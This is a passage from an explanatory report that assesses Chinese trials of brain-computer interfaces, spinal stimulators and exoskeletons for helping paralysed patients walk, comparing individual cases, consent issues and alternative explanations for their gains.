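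It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from him learning to produce a clearer signal. Staff were probably adjusting the decoder and the stimulation as well, and his muscles may have become stronger. Yang told Sixth Tone that patients need weeks or even months of practice before a machine can decode their intentions. Yet the Lausanne participant controlled his hip muscles after less than two minutes of calibration. Electrode placement, the decoder and the patient's remaining nerve connections could all explain the difference.

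Fudan's patients train for five to seven hours a day. At that rate they would reach the 260 hours of Xuanwu's yearly plan in 37 to 52 days, so patients at the two hospitals have had very different amounts of practice "two weeks after surgery". But Xuanwu's 260 hours cover only work with the combined system, and its trial without a brain interface adds at least three hours of other rehabilitation a day, according to Biotech Hunter's listing.

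The university's newspaper and Haixia Dushibao together give this timeline for Fudan's first patient:

| Day after surgery | What he did | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slowly bent his right leg | Lying in bed |
| 3 | Moved both legs under brain control | Not reported |
| 10 | Stepped with both legs | Suspended in a harness |
| 14 | Walked more than 5 metres; quickly raised his right leg over a moving obstacle | Suspended, with a standing frame |
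| 49 | Took longer and higher steps, with less stimulation than when he left hospital | Suspended, with a walker |

The patient used a harness for the walk on day 14, but 陈 and 栾 mention only the standing frame. The frame alone would put the walk on the fourth rung of the ladder, but the harness puts it on the second. He was still using a harness on day 49. A harness lets patients practise the movement before they can carry their full weight or keep their balance. Reports should state how much of the patient's weight the harness supports, and these do not.

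Progress can also stall or reverse. 健闻咨询 followed a man with a hand implant who, in his third month, could no longer pick up a large block or a beer can. An engineer suggested that his stiff fingers had wedged the objects in place until training relaxed them. He later stopped training for two months because he saw no progress. Training could conceivably cause the same problem for people who rely on stiffness in their legs to stand.

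### Expectations and consent

Wang Yihe runs a weekly screening clinic at Xuanwu, where many patients arrive believing that the implant will return them to normal. Wang tells them that this is practically impossible and that some patients do not benefit. Wang compares today's devices to the first brick-sized mobile phones and tells patients they can accept one now or wait for something like a smartphone. At Tiantan, Yang tells most candidates "Not yet" and posts daily videos to correct what people have seen online.

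Doctors can also raise expectations. 健闻咨询 describes a man who hesitated on the day he went into hospital for a brain implant to restore hand movement. He worried about having a hole in his skull for something that might not work, or might help only one hand. A doctor showed him a video of the patient who had had the implant longest lifting a leg, and he decided it was worth the gamble. However, the implant's trials did not train or measure leg movement. A video of the best result is a poor basis for consent unless the patient also hears about other patients' results.

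Ethics committees are supposed to guard against this, but Zhang and Liu report that many committee members know little about BCIs. The clinical teams spend a lot of time explaining the technology, the risks and the possible benefits to them, so the members learn much of what they know about BCIs from the teams seeking their approval.

Before agreeing to a trial like Xuanwu's, a patient should hear at least the following:

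- The trial mainly tests safety and whether the devices work together. Nobody can predict how much a particular patient will gain, and a good result may still mean walking with braces and crutches.
- The operation involves both the head and the spine. A patient who gives up on the training will still have the implants until surgeons remove them.
- The training takes a year and may require a relative to give up work or move to another city.
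- An MRI scan may be impossible while the devices are in place, since the hospital excludes people who will need one.
- The team should explain who will maintain the implants after the trial, and what happens if a manufacturer closes.
- Joining may affect access to later trials. Xuanwu accepts people who already have a BCI or spinal stimulator, but other hospitals may not.
- The alternatives include spinal stimulation alone, training with an EEG cap, and waiting.

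Doctors should also ask what the patient most wants back. A man in his thirties who had applied to every trial he could find told Sixth Tone that he most wanted to regain control of his bladder and bowels. Xuanwu's registration lists movement, nerve function and quality of life as measures of benefit, so the trial could succeed without restoring that control.

Cost can also put pressure on patients to join. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports that people who qualify for a trial of Beinao-1 at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou can join free of charge. This is fairer than charging them for an experiment, but a family that has spent its savings on treatment will find a free place hard to refuse. Xuanwu accepts patients from the age of 14. The youngest need particular care because they would live with the consequences for longest and their parents would normally have to consent too.

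## What happened to the patients

Public accounts describe results for at least eight people with spinal cord injuries who trained to walk with a brain interface in China. Four were Fudan's patients, one was Xuanwu's, and three other hospitals each treated one using scalp recordings. All eight reportedly improved, but they need very different amounts of support, and only the Xuanwu patient has a published AIS grade.

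This total excludes more than 20 people with Zhejiang University's muscle-controlled stimulator. 吴 and colleagues describe them under a headline about brain-computer interfaces.

### Fudan's four patients

Surgeons in Shanghai operated on four men between 8 January and 3 March 2025, the first three at Zhongshan Hospital and the fourth at Huashan Hospital. China Daily's *Novel surgery helps paralyzed patients get back on their feet* (2025) reports that all four were in their thirties and that accidents at work had paralysed them. All were born in the 1990s, so they were between 30 and 35.

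The first patient, Lin, was a 34-year-old from Guangdong province who had been unable to walk for two years after a fall. He had already tried rehabilitation in Kunming, Guangzhou and Beijing. He applied on 5 October 2024, the day he read Fudan's call for volunteers, according to the university's newspaper. Fudan describes his paralysis as complete but gives no AIS grade.

Lin first bent one leg in bed. He was stepping in a harness on day 10 and, with a standing frame added, walked more than 5 metres on day 14. That is the second rung, and he was still on it on day 49. Lin told China Daily that the 5 metres depended on his own intentions. He may well be right that he controlled the steps, but he didn't say how much of his weight the harness carried.

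The second patient, Zhao, came from Hebei province and had surgery on 5 February. His leg muscles had wasted so badly that the clinical team doubted he could lift his legs. On the third day he lifted and straightened them while sitting. He later stood up, though Ding Jing, the head of neurology at Zhongshan, did not say what support he had. Ding told Haixia Dushibao that Zhao wanted his mother to see him standing.

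Wen, from Shandong province, followed on 25 February. The best place for his spinal electrode was next to the screws from an earlier operation on his broken spine, and the team hesitated before going ahead. He lifted his legs within an hour of the operation. By day 7 he was striding between parallel bars in a suspension harness and stepping over obstacles, three days sooner than Lin's first suspended steps. The team may have become better at adjusting the system, or Wen's injury may have been milder, but it is impossible to tell without AIS grades.

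The fourth man, Zhou, was a sailor hurt in Serbia. He had surgery on 3 March and moved his legs the next day, according to Fudan University. No later results are reported for him apart from the group's.

China Daily opened its article of 7 March by saying that the surgery had restored the four men's ability to walk independently. One of them, Zhou, had been operated on only four days earlier. Further down, the article excludes him and explains that the other three walked "independently" with the support of suspension devices. All three were on the second rung. In these stories, "independently" usually means that the patient, not a therapist, starts the movement.

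### Two errors in Fudan's English account

The first three operations took place in 2025. Fudan University's English news page of 5 March 2025 wrongly dates them to January and February 2024, and it has also misled readers about who the patients were. The university's newspaper gives the exact days, and in December 2025 Jia Fumin told Fudan University that the first operation had been on 8 January "this year". The 2024 dates are also impossible because Lin did not volunteer until October 2024.

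The page also treats two patients as one. It begins with Zhou, who had surgery at Huashan on 3 March, and continues with Lin, who had surgery at Zhongshan almost eight weeks earlier. Zhou's history is therefore uncertain. The page describes him as paralysed for two years, but that was true of Lin and may have been copied from Lin's case.

The accounts also differ on smaller details. Lin fell 3 metres according to the university's newspaper, nearly 4 according to Haixia Dushibao and 4 according to the English page, which adds that he had bleeding in the brain. The bleeding could affect the result, since the decoder depends on signals from a working motor cortex, but the accounts do not say where in the brain it was or whether it left any damage.

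### Fudan after one year

In the latest report on the four men, dated 28 September 2026, 陈 and 栾 said that all of them could step forward under brain control with the help of aids during a year of follow-up. This is a better result than the early videos because it covers every patient and shows that the system kept working beyond the first few weeks.

The men's result at one year is hard to place on the ladder because 陈 and 栾 do not name the aids. All four men had reached the fourth rung if the aids were frames or crutches and they carried their own weight, but they were on the second, where Lin had been on day 10, if they still needed a harness. 陈 and 栾 also do not give a distance or speed for any of the men at one year.

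Progress may have slowed. In March 2025 the team told China Daily that it wanted the patients to walk without suspension, which might take six months to a year. In December 2025, eleven months after Lin's operation, Jia was still asking whether people who walk with weight support two weeks after surgery could eventually walk without it. If one of his patients had already done so, he would probably have said so. One of them may have managed it in the following weeks, but the team would have had good reason to announce that.

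In the September story, Jia said the surgery had enabled the patients to walk within two weeks, but the reporters wrote that some patients could step with aids after about two weeks. The reporters' version fits the individual cases better. The early results still surprised the team. Jia recalled that the team had allowed three weeks for patients to start stepping under brain control, and that colleagues had considered this too ambitious.

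The story appeared almost 21 months after Lin's operation and almost 19 months after Zhou's. There is no public information on how the men walk now or whether they use the system at home.

### Xuanwu: one man with three names

Xuanwu's patient appears under three names, so he could easily be mistaken for three people. Xinhua calls him Zhiping, Zhang and Liu call him Wang Zhiming, and 字母榜's *脑机接口，让一些瘫痪患者站起来了* (2026), a feature on a self-publishing platform, calls him Xiao Wang. The details match: a road accident about six years ago, an operation at Xuanwu in 2025 that combined Beinao-1 with spinal stimulation, and an improvement from a complete to an incomplete injury.

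He was 24 when an overturned lorry trapped him, so he was about 29 at surgery. He lost all feeling below the navel, which usually indicates an injury near the tenth thoracic segment. Doctors graded the injury AIS A and told him he would depend on a wheelchair for life. At least two years of acupuncture, electrotherapy and massage had no clear effect.

He began walking with braces and crutches after five months. In August 2026, about 15 months after surgery, Zhang and Liu described him walking out of his front door, leaning on his supports with both hands and chatting with his twin daughters. 字母榜 reports that he uses either two crutches or a walker. This puts him on the fourth rung. The evidence is stronger than for the Fudan group because several accounts mention the same supports, though none of them gives the distance he walked.

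Early in his training, a step could stop if his mind wandered. If he can now chat while walking, either the brain control has become much easier or he no longer uses it when he walks at home. Xinhua writes that he walks by just imagining the movements, but 字母榜 uses a similar description for walking in the exoskeleton, the third rung. He seems to have two ways of walking, and it is unclear whether the brain implant or the spinal stimulator plays any part in the one he uses at home.

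Zhang and Liu report that his grade rose from A to C. The hospital described his injury to Xinhua as "incomplete", which could also mean grade B. Grade C fits what he can do, and the muscle weakness typical of that grade would explain why he needs braces. Neither Zhang and Liu nor the hospital says whether the examiner switched his devices off, as ASIA's committee recommends. If the devices were off, the new grade would be evidence of lasting recovery.

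He also regained control of his bladder and bowels after years of incontinence. Many people with spinal cord injuries want this more than walking, and it could change his daily life more than a few steps with crutches. This recovery is also consistent with grade C, which doctors can assign based on voluntary anal contraction.

Zhang Lei, the general manager of the company behind Beinao-1, told Xinhua that the case challenged the belief that the effects of an old spinal cord injury are irreversible. The case suggests that a person can improve five years after an injury, but participants in Lausanne had already shown something similar, and one patient cannot show how often it happens. The trial is supposed to include two more people, whose results will be more informative than further coverage of the first patient.

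### Spinal cord patients who used a scalp cap

The patient at Shanghai Tongji Hospital, Ye Chunlin, injured his thoracic spinal cord in a fall. Before he joined the study, surgeons had repaired the fracture, relieved the pressure on the cord and implanted a stimulator. His muscles had already improved from complete paralysis to slight movement. City News Service describes his injury as complete, but if he could make those movements with the stimulator off, it was probably incomplete by the time he first used the EEG cap.

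After training with the full system, he stood independently for the first time since the accident six or seven months earlier. The April 2026 article opens by reporting that he can "stand and walk autonomously", but according to a picture caption he walks with the system's assistance. Ye said his goal for the year was to walk with a cane. He was on the third rung, since he still needed the exoskeleton. City News Service does not give his age, his AIS grade, how far he walked or how long he trained.

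The longest walking distance reported for any of the eight spinal cord patients is 200 metres, by Ms Wang, 52, at Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital. She too had injured herself in a fall. After conventional rehabilitation she still could not stand and had severe spasms. She arrived in October 2025 and received a spinal stimulator and training with an EEG-controlled exoskeleton. Half a month into treatment she could lift her legs off the bed, and after a month she could walk with a walker. In September 2026 Jin and Yang reported that she could walk the 200 metres independently and wanted to climb two flights of stairs next.

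Taken literally, this is the fifth rung, and 40 times the distance that Lin covered on day 14. But "independently" may again mean less than it seems, because it could also describe someone who uses a walker without a therapist's help. Jin and Yang do not say whether she had stopped using the walker, whether the stimulator was on, what her AIS grade was or when she fell. Someone with an incomplete injury and a fair amount of remaining strength would have had a much better chance of reaching 200 metres, so her result is weak evidence of what the same treatment could do for a person with grade A.

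Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou treated a patient who could not walk after a neck injury. In a feature, 字母榜 reports that the patient wore an EEG cap and imagined lifting a leg and stepping. After a month the patient stood up and could slowly take two or three steps. 字母榜 does not mention what supported the patient, so these steps could belong on almost any rung above the first. It also claims that people can eventually walk without the EEG equipment, using simple braces and crutches, but gives no example of an EEG-cap patient who has done so.

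### Patients whose paralysis began in the brain

Some of the most impressive stories are about people with intact spinal cords. Ms Hu, the 36-year-old treated with HanBRAIN ZhiXing at Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan, lost the use of her left side after surgery for a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. After less than a month of training with the EEG cap and exoskeleton, she could walk and climb stairs without assistance, which is the fifth rung.

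Her condition before training was very different from Lin's. She was paralysed on one side, so she presumably had a strong right leg to stand on, and commands from the undamaged parts of her brain could still travel down the cord. People often improve without special equipment in the first months after brain surgery, but Zhang does not report how long after the tumour operation the patient began training.

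Zhang Xin, head of the hospital's neurological rehabilitation department, said that the system had cut recovery time by more than half compared with traditional rehabilitation. He gave no figures for either group. The company claims that its decoder recognises intentions with an accuracy of "up to 97 percent", but this is a best case and does not measure how many patients learned to walk. Zhang describes the result of only one of the system's users at Zhongnan, Hu. Results from users with spinal cord injuries would be much more relevant here.

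Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital reported an even faster recovery. Ms Shen, aged 27, was paralysed on her left side after a brain haemorrhage, and six months of rehabilitation had helped her little. She could not stand or walk alone, and her left hand had stiffened into a claw. In late April 2026 surgeons implanted a spinal stimulator. She then trained with two EEG systems, one for the arms and legs and one for the hand, alongside ordinary rehabilitation. Ten days later she could open and close the hand and walk by herself while a therapist gave spoken instructions.

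Her walk seems to belong on the fifth rung, but Jin and Yang don't say how far she walked. Their article appeared in September, almost five months after her operation, but describes only the first ten days, so it doesn't show whether she kept improving. Her muscle stiffness fell sharply in those ten days, and this alone may have freed movements she was already capable of.

Two other cases are reported in too little detail to assess. 字母榜 describes a 34-year-old stroke patient who trained with EEG at the same Zhejiang hospital but does not report the outcome. Zhang mentions a man in Chongqing who regained movement in a leg with the help of a BCI but does not say whether he can walk.

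### When the result disappointed

The clearest accounts of poor results come from reporting by Zhang and Liu, who spoke to a patient's daughter and an unnamed neurologist. The hospitals' announcements, by contrast, describe successes, so there are probably other disappointing cases that the public has not heard about.

One woman had a brain haemorrhage in April 2024 that damaged her speech and left her right side completely immobile. In September 2025 her daughter read about BCIs on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, and took her to a leading hospital in central China for a trial of an EEG system. In the trial, the mother imagined raising her hand and kicking her leg. The training was planned to last 15 days, but they left on day 13 because they saw no obvious change in her body.

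She had completed nearly all of the planned course, so she probably lost little of the expected benefit by leaving early. Two weeks may be too short. The man with a spinal cord injury whom Lim and colleagues cite needed 21 weeks to gain good control of an EEG system. But Hu improved in less than a month and Shen in ten days, and a family that has seen such stories will naturally expect some change within two weeks.

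Before receiving an implant, the neurologist's patient was paralysed on one side, needed someone's support to walk and could not hold a spoon. The team hoped that three months of training would restore basic self-care. More than a year later, in August 2026, the rehabilitation hospital sent the neurologist a video of the patient walking along a corridor with the right hand on the rail and the left clenched in a fist. The patient took about 30 steps a minute, less than a third of the ordinary rate.

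The patient can now grip objects, but only fairly thick ones, and still depends on others for some daily care. The neurologist called the improvement fairly clear but a little short of what the team had expected. He blamed recordings that capture too little brain activity and systems that are still poor at turning those signals into muscle movement.

This "disappointing" patient is on the same rung of the ladder as Xuanwu's celebrated one, because both walk with support from their arms. They differ mostly in where they started and what their doctors had promised, which a bare statement that a patient "can now walk" leaves out. A person who could already walk with help and hoped to eat unaided has gained less than a person who had no movement in either leg.

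### Movement with the device off

Fudan University's newspaper reported in March 2025 that Lin could control some paralysed muscles without stimulation less than two weeks after surgery, compared with about six months in the Lausanne study. When he returned to the hospital in late February, normal feeling extended further down his body than before. He had tingling in his feet, felt his leg muscles tighten when he stood, and was beginning to sense when he needed the toilet.

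The first three patients also began to sweat from their legs again, and Jia told China Daily that this indicated a reshaping of the nerves. The nerves that control sweating belong to a different system from those that move the legs, so the return of sweating does not show that movement commands were crossing the injury.

Haixia Dushibao reported that, in another test, the first two patients could still step with weak stimulation when the team turned off the brain decoding. This shows that those steps did not need the decoder, but it does not show lasting recovery, because the stimulator was still running. It also raises the question of how much the decoder had contributed to their earlier steps.

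A year and a half later, 陈 and 栾 wrote that some of the patients had gained voluntary control of some muscles they had previously struggled to control, even without stimulation from the system. They do not identify the patients or the muscles, or say how strong the movements were, so the claim could cover movements as slight as a flicker in one thigh. Nobody has reported that any of the four can walk with the system off, and the team says it is still studying the effect.

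Jia hopes for much more, and told the university's newspaper that three to five years of training might reconnect the nerves well enough for patients to give up the device. The one-year results do not rule this out, but they offer little support for it yet.

The evidence of lasting recovery is strongest for Hu, who had no implant and climbed stairs without assistance, which implies that she had taken off the exoskeleton. Among the patients with spinal cord injuries, it may be strongest for Xuanwu's patient, if doctors regraded his injury with the devices off.

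### Who was first

Almost every team claims a first, and most of these claims can be true at once because each involves a slightly different combination of equipment and patient.

In December 2025 Fudan University incorrectly claimed the world's first proof-of-concept operations with a brain-spine interface. The Lausanne group published its result in 2023, and Fudan's own newspaper calls that study the only precedent. A narrower claim, that Lin was the first person with complete paraplegia to step with a "minimally invasive" brain-spine interface, is plausible but depends on how Fudan defines "minimally invasive". The claim to the first use of a single three-in-one implant is weaker, because the first four patients probably did not receive it.

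Xuanwu's claim to a world first is also true only in a narrow sense. Xinhua calls the operation the world's first simultaneous implantation of Beinao-1 and a spinal stimulator that changes its pattern during the step. Few others could have done this, because Beinao-1 is a particular Chinese product. Zhang and Liu describe the patient as the first in the world to receive an epidural BCI, spinal stimulation and an exoskeleton together. The Lausanne participant had already received the first two in separate operations, so the new elements at Xuanwu were the single session and the exoskeleton.

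In April 2026, Tongji claimed China's first clinical use of EEG, spinal stimulation and an exoskeleton together, and China's first case of true consciousness-controlled walking through non-invasive recording. Ms Wang's treatment at Zhejiang from October 2025 casts doubt on both claims. If Ye stood up shortly before the article appeared, his accident happened in about September 2025, and he had to recover from surgery, receive a stimulator and complete rehabilitation before he joined the study. Ms Wang therefore probably used the combination first, although Ye could have been first if his breakthrough came several months before the hospital announced it.

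According to the Wuhan claim, Hu is the first reported brain tumour patient in China to regain walking through non-invasive BCI training. This category is so narrow that a competing case at another hospital would be surprising.

### The cases compared

The table gives each patient's latest result and the highest rung that the description supports. AIS grades do not apply to paralysis that begins in the brain.

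| Patient and age | Injury and AIS grade | System | Time since surgery or start of treatment | Result, support and distance | Rung | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, 34 | Spinal cord, described as complete; grade not reported | Fudan brain-spine interface | 49 days | Walked with a walker in a harness; more than 5 m with a frame and harness on day 14 | 2 | Haixia Dushibao; 复旦大学 |
| Zhao, 30s | Spinal cord; grade not reported | Fudan | About a month | Walked in a harness; distance not reported | 2 | China Daily |
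| Wen, 30s | Spinal cord; grade not reported | Fudan | 7 days | Walked between parallel bars in a harness; distance not reported | 2 | China Daily |
| Zhou, 30s | Spinal cord; grade not reported | Fudan | 1 day | Moved his legs | 1 | Fudan University |
| All four Fudan patients | As above | Fudan | Within one year | Stepped with unspecified aids; distance not reported | 4, or 2 if still in a harness | 陈 and 栾 |
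| Wang Zhiming, about 29 | Spinal cord; A before, C after | Beinao-1, spinal stimulator and exoskeleton | About 15 months | Walks with braces and crutches or a walker; distance not reported | 4 | Zhang and Liu; Xinhua |
| Ye Chunlin, age not reported | Thoracic spinal cord, described as complete; grade not reported | EEG, spinal stimulator and exoskeleton | Not reported | Stood independently; walked with the system; distance not reported | 3 | City News Service |
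| Ms Wang, 52 | Spinal cord; grade not reported | EEG, spinal stimulator and exoskeleton | About 11 months | Walked 200 m "independently" | 5, or 4 if with a walker | Jin and Yang |
| Zhujiang patient, age not reported | Spinal cord in the neck; grade not reported | EEG | 1 month | Two or three steps; support not reported | Unclear | 字母榜 |
| Ms Hu, 36 | One-sided paralysis after brain tumour surgery | EEG and exoskeleton | Less than 1 month | Walked and climbed stairs unaided; distance not reported | 5 | Zhang |
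| Ms Shen, 27 | One-sided paralysis after brain haemorrhage | EEG and spinal stimulator | 10 days | Walked with spoken guidance; distance not reported | 5 | Jin and Yang |
| Neurologist's patient, age not reported | One-sided paralysis | Brain implant | More than 1 year | Walks with a handrail; distance not reported | 4 | Zhang and Liu |
| Mother who left a trial, age not reported | One-sided paralysis after brain haemorrhage | EEG | 13 days | No visible change | None | Zhang and Liu |

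## Judging whether the brain interface made the difference

Patients in the Chinese trials used a brain interface alongside long hours of training and, in most cases, spinal stimulation, an exoskeleton or both. The interface may have contributed little or nothing to a patient's improvement. In the Fudan and Xuanwu systems, it is the part that requires surgery on the head, so it matters how much it contributes.

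### Other explanations for a gain

The main alternative explanation for improved walking is spinal stimulation alone, because people have walked with it without a brain interface, and another is training. Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues describe eWALK, a trial that randomly assigned 50 people with long-standing spinal cord injuries to stimulation through the skin or a sham version. Both groups did the same walking training, and both improved by about 2.5 levels on the Walking Index for Spinal Cord Injury II (WISCI II), which runs from 0 (unable to stand or take assisted steps) to 20 (walking 10 metres with no aid, brace or helper). The stimulated group gained 0.1 levels less than the sham group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 levels less to 1.5 more.

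eWALK shows that patients who train hard can improve even when the device adds no measurable benefit. It does not show that implants are useless, because stimulation through the skin is less precise than epidural stimulation. Some implant programmes also involve a lot of training. *Epidural Electrical Stimulation Within an Integrated Rehabilitation Pathway* (2026) followed 32 people with neck injuries, 31 of them AIS grade A, who received a stimulator and about 1,087 hours of prescribed therapy in a year. Among the 26 with complete data, the average score for independence in daily life rose from 14.8 to 32.4 out of 100. Because the study had no comparison group, it makes no claim about what caused the improvement.

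Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat training as a distortion to be removed. They compare stimulation to a drug that helps people learn, which could only be tested on people taking language classes. This is a fair point about stimulation, but researchers could still give two groups the same classes and only one group the drug. None of the Chinese teams has reported such a comparison for a brain interface.

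An exoskeleton's motors may produce the wearer's steps, but the exoskeleton could also help the wearer recover. *Research progress on the effects of epidural electrical stimulation* (2026) describes stimulation plus an exoskeleton as a composite treatment, in which the exoskeleton adds many repetitions of a guided step. A patient who later walks without the exoskeleton may have benefited from this repetition, whether or not brain signals triggered each step.

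Surviving nerve fibres also affect the result. In the University of Louisville study of four people, the two who walked over ground had grade B injuries, with some feeling left, and the other two had grade A injuries. Scans are a less reliable guide, because among 13 people who all moved their legs during stimulation, the force they produced did not correlate with any marker on the scans.

Natural recovery is a more likely explanation for the Shanghai Tongji patient, whose accident was recent, than for Xuanwu's first patient. Expectation could also contribute. Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues cite evidence that people with spinal cord injuries can improve after a placebo.

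Finally, teams may report mainly their successes. The same review cites an analysis of 13 case series of epidural stimulation, covering 88 participants. Every publication supported the treatment, and none reported a significant failure. Treatments for severe injuries rarely work so consistently, so some failures have probably gone unpublished.

### Stepping with stimulation alone

The Louisville group reported its first case in 2011. The patient, who had a grade B injury, did 170 sessions of walking training over 26 months before receiving a stimulator. After the operation and another 80 sessions, the patient could stand with full weight on the legs while the stimulator was on. Training alone is unlikely to explain this, because the patient had already trained for more than two years before the operation, but this was only one patient.

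The Mayo Clinic's patient, who could step only with the stimulator on, had a grade A injury. He trained about three times a week for 43 weeks and learned to walk with a walker.

The Lausanne group's spatiotemporal stimulation worked much faster, within a week in three people with incomplete injuries and within a day in the three with complete paralysis. *Epidural Electrical Stimulation for Functional Recovery in Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2025) classifies the group's results, including those of the nine-person study, as weight-supported walking. Fudan's patients reached this second rung of the ladder with a brain interface after seven to ten days, so the speed of their early results is weak evidence that the decoder was responsible. The Lausanne participants also trained four or five times a week for about five months, which may explain why some of them could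 later walk with the stimulator off.

A team in Singapore used a similar combination to Xuanwu's but without a decoder. Its patients received a stimulator, trained in an exoskeleton and practised imagining movements, but the imagined movements did not control the equipment. Wang, Bieshanbieke and colleagues report that two people with no movement below the injury walked over ground independently within a month of starting this training. They may have used aids or braces, because walking with these counts as independent under the team's later protocol.

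At Beijing's Tiantan Hospital, Ren and colleagues compared stimulation plus physical therapy with therapy alone. All 21 patients had incomplete injuries that were at least six months old. Eleven agreed to a stimulator and ten chose therapy only. After 19 to 25 months, leg strength improved in four of the eleven stimulated patients and in none of the ten who had therapy alone. Muscle stiffness improved in all eleven stimulated patients and in two of the other ten. The article describes two of the stimulated patients in detail, and both could walk with a walker, which is the fourth rung.

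If stimulation had no effect on strength, all four improvements would fall in the stimulated group by chance about one time in 18. The patients also chose their own treatment, and everyone knew who had a stimulator. The stimulated group began with stiffer muscles, so it had more room to improve. The article reports a significant difference in bowel function between the groups in one place and no significant difference in another. Within two weeks of surgery, stiffness had fallen in all eleven patients and feeling had improved in ten. Expectation might explain these early changes, but training cannot, because the patients were still in bed and receiving no therapy.

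More recent studies also produced walking movements without recording from the brain. Brown University's *Study* describes three people with complete injuries who had electrodes above and below the injury for two weeks. Stimulation below the injury activated the leg muscles. Stimulation above it produced sensations in areas such as the chest, which the participants learned to interpret as the position of the knee or the foot landing. They made walking movements on a treadmill, with a harness and help from therapists, while accurately reporting when their feet struck the ground. *Non-invasive spinal neuromodulation enables stepping in children with complete spinal cord injury* (2025) extends this work to stimulation through the skin, combined with training and the child's own effort to step.

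### The patients in Hangzhou

China's largest reported group is at Zhejiang University's Second Affiliated Hospital, where more than 20 people have received the stimulator that responds to signals from the leg muscles. The first patient, 61-year-old Mr Jin, broke his spine in a fall in October 2024 and was diagnosed with complete paraplegia. Four months of rehabilitation brought little improvement. Surgeons implanted the system in March 2025, and he was bending and lifting his legs on the third day.

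Zhejiang University reported that he could stand and walk "unaided" within 15 days. By June 2025 he could also turn corners, climb stairs and walk down slopes, and he had regained bowel control and some feeling in his legs, with better bladder function. But 吴 and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that he walks independently with a stick or crutch. He may have lost some ability, or "unaided" may have meant without another person's help. In the second case, he was on the fourth rung throughout.

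Mr Jin had surgery only about five months after his fall. He would not have qualified for Xuanwu's brain-interface trial, which requires an injury at least six months old. Natural recovery is therefore a serious possibility, although his improvement within days of surgery suggests that the stimulation helped.

The Russian girl, named in the Chinese article as 薇拉 (probably Vera), was nine when a road accident in June 2025 paralysed her legs. Hospitals in Russia could not restore any movement, and she came to the Hangzhou hospital in April 2026. At first her legs only twitched occasionally, but then she learned to bend her toes. Three months after surgery she could step forward with a walker, and 吴 and colleagues watched her do so on 24 August with a therapist's help. She is also on the fourth rung. Natural recovery is less likely than for Mr Jin because she began treatment about ten months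 after her accident, but she too trained intensively.

吴 and colleagues write that the other patients recovered to different degrees but give no numbers, which makes the series hard to use as evidence. If one patient in ten would learn to walk with aids through training and natural recovery alone, a group of 20 would have about a 61% chance of including at least two such patients. A table of all the results, including the failures, would be much more informative than two good cases.

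Even so, Mr Jin and the girl, who had no brain implants, reached the same level of walking as Xuanwu's first patient. The reports give no AIS grades, so their injuries may have been milder. Their results still mean that walking with crutches or a walker after a severe injury does not by itself show that a brain interface worked.

### A possible comparison at Xuanwu

Xuanwu Hospital may soon have better evidence from its earlier trial, NCT06881134, which combines a spinal stimulator with an exoskeleton but has no brain implant. Capital Medical University lists ten planned participants, who train in the exoskeleton for at least an hour a day in two sessions. Doctors assess them on the same schedule as in the three-person brain-interface trial, so the hospital could compare the two groups at each stage.

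The trial began on 13 October 2024 and was due to end on 31 October 2026. In April 2026 it was still listed as recruiting, with no results posted. Someone who joined that month could not complete a year of follow-up before April 2027, so either the trial is late or the listing was out of date.

The comparison would be imperfect because the hospital did not assign patients to the two trials at random. People accepted for a brain implant may be healthier or more determined, and staff may have become more skilled between the trials. The numbers are also small. If all three brain-interface patients learned to walk with crutches and five of the ten others did, a difference at least that favourable to the interface would arise by chance about one time in five, even if the interface made no difference. The comparison would be more persuasive as evidence that the interface was unnecessary. If most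 of the ten did as well as the first brain-interface patient, there would be little reason to think that he needed the implant.

### What the Lausanne patient gained

The best evidence for the brain interface comes from the man in Lausanne, because he had used spinal stimulation for years before he received the interface. He could not walk independently when he joined the first trial, seven years after his accident. Five months of stimulation and training enabled him to step with a wheeled walker while the stimulator was on, and he recovered some movement with it off. He then used the stimulator at home for about three years, but his recovery stopped during that time.

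After surgeons added the brain implants, he completed 40 training sessions of one to three hours over 15 weeks. Lorach and colleagues report that he became better at bending his hips without stimulation and could lift his leg against gravity. His score for light touch rose by four points. With the whole system off, he could walk 10 metres with crutches and no helper. Six physiotherapists scored videos of his walking without knowing when each was recorded, and also found an improvement.

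His WISCI II score rose from 6 to 16, which means he went from needing a walker, braces and a helper to needing only crutches. However, this change covers both trials, so some of it dates from the earlier years of stimulation without a brain interface.

Gadot and Lu describe the benefit as present while the device was on, but not shown to persist without it. That understates the original result, which includes walking with the device off. The group measured both the improvement in his natural ability and the extra help from the device, which are separate effects.

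When he tried to raise his foot while standing, his hip muscles were five times as active with the interface on as with it off, but the group compared only three attempts in each condition. In the walking test, his steps stopped when the interface was switched off, which Sivan and colleagues take as support for the importance of the link from brain to spine. But the decoder controlled the stimulation, so switching off the interface presumably stopped the pulses too. The test therefore shows that he needed stimulation at that stage, but not that his brain signals had to control it. The same problem affects the finding that he climbed and descended a ramp twice as fast with the interface, because the comparison was with no stimulation.

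In a more useful comparison, the participant walked on a treadmill with the same stimulation programmes controlled by either his brain signals or motion sensors on his feet. The researchers analysed 26 measurements of movement and muscle activity and found that brain control brought his walking markedly closer to that of healthy people. Over ground, the sensors' poor timing impaired his walking. This is direct evidence that the brain interface improved his control, but it comes from only one man, who knew which system he was using, and the paper does not report that the order was randomised.

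It is harder to say why he recovered further with the device off. The brain interface was new, but so were the 40 supervised sessions, which followed years of use at home. The sessions concentrated on his hips, which improved most. Brain-controlled stimulation could explain this, but so could ordinary training of those muscles. He had also had surgery on both feet a year before the second trial, to fuse joints and move or cut tendons. The researchers excluded one muscle score because of the surgery, which could also have affected his walking.

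Lorach and colleagues expect recovery to depend on the severity of the injury. Their participant's injury was incomplete, so the result gives little idea of what would happen in a person with no surviving connection across the injury.

### Why linking intention to stimulation might help

When a person tries to step, surviving fibres carry a weak command to the lower spinal cord. A brain-spine interface detects the same attempt and stimulates the same neurons. In theory, if the two signals arrive together often enough, the connections from the surviving fibres may become stronger, because connections between nerve cells tend to strengthen when the cells are active together. The natural command might eventually be strong enough to move the leg by itself.

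Researchers could test two predictions of this theory. Stimulation should produce more lasting recovery when it coincides with the person's attempt to move than when it comes at other times. A person with no surviving fibres should gain movement only while the device is on, since there is no natural connection to strengthen.

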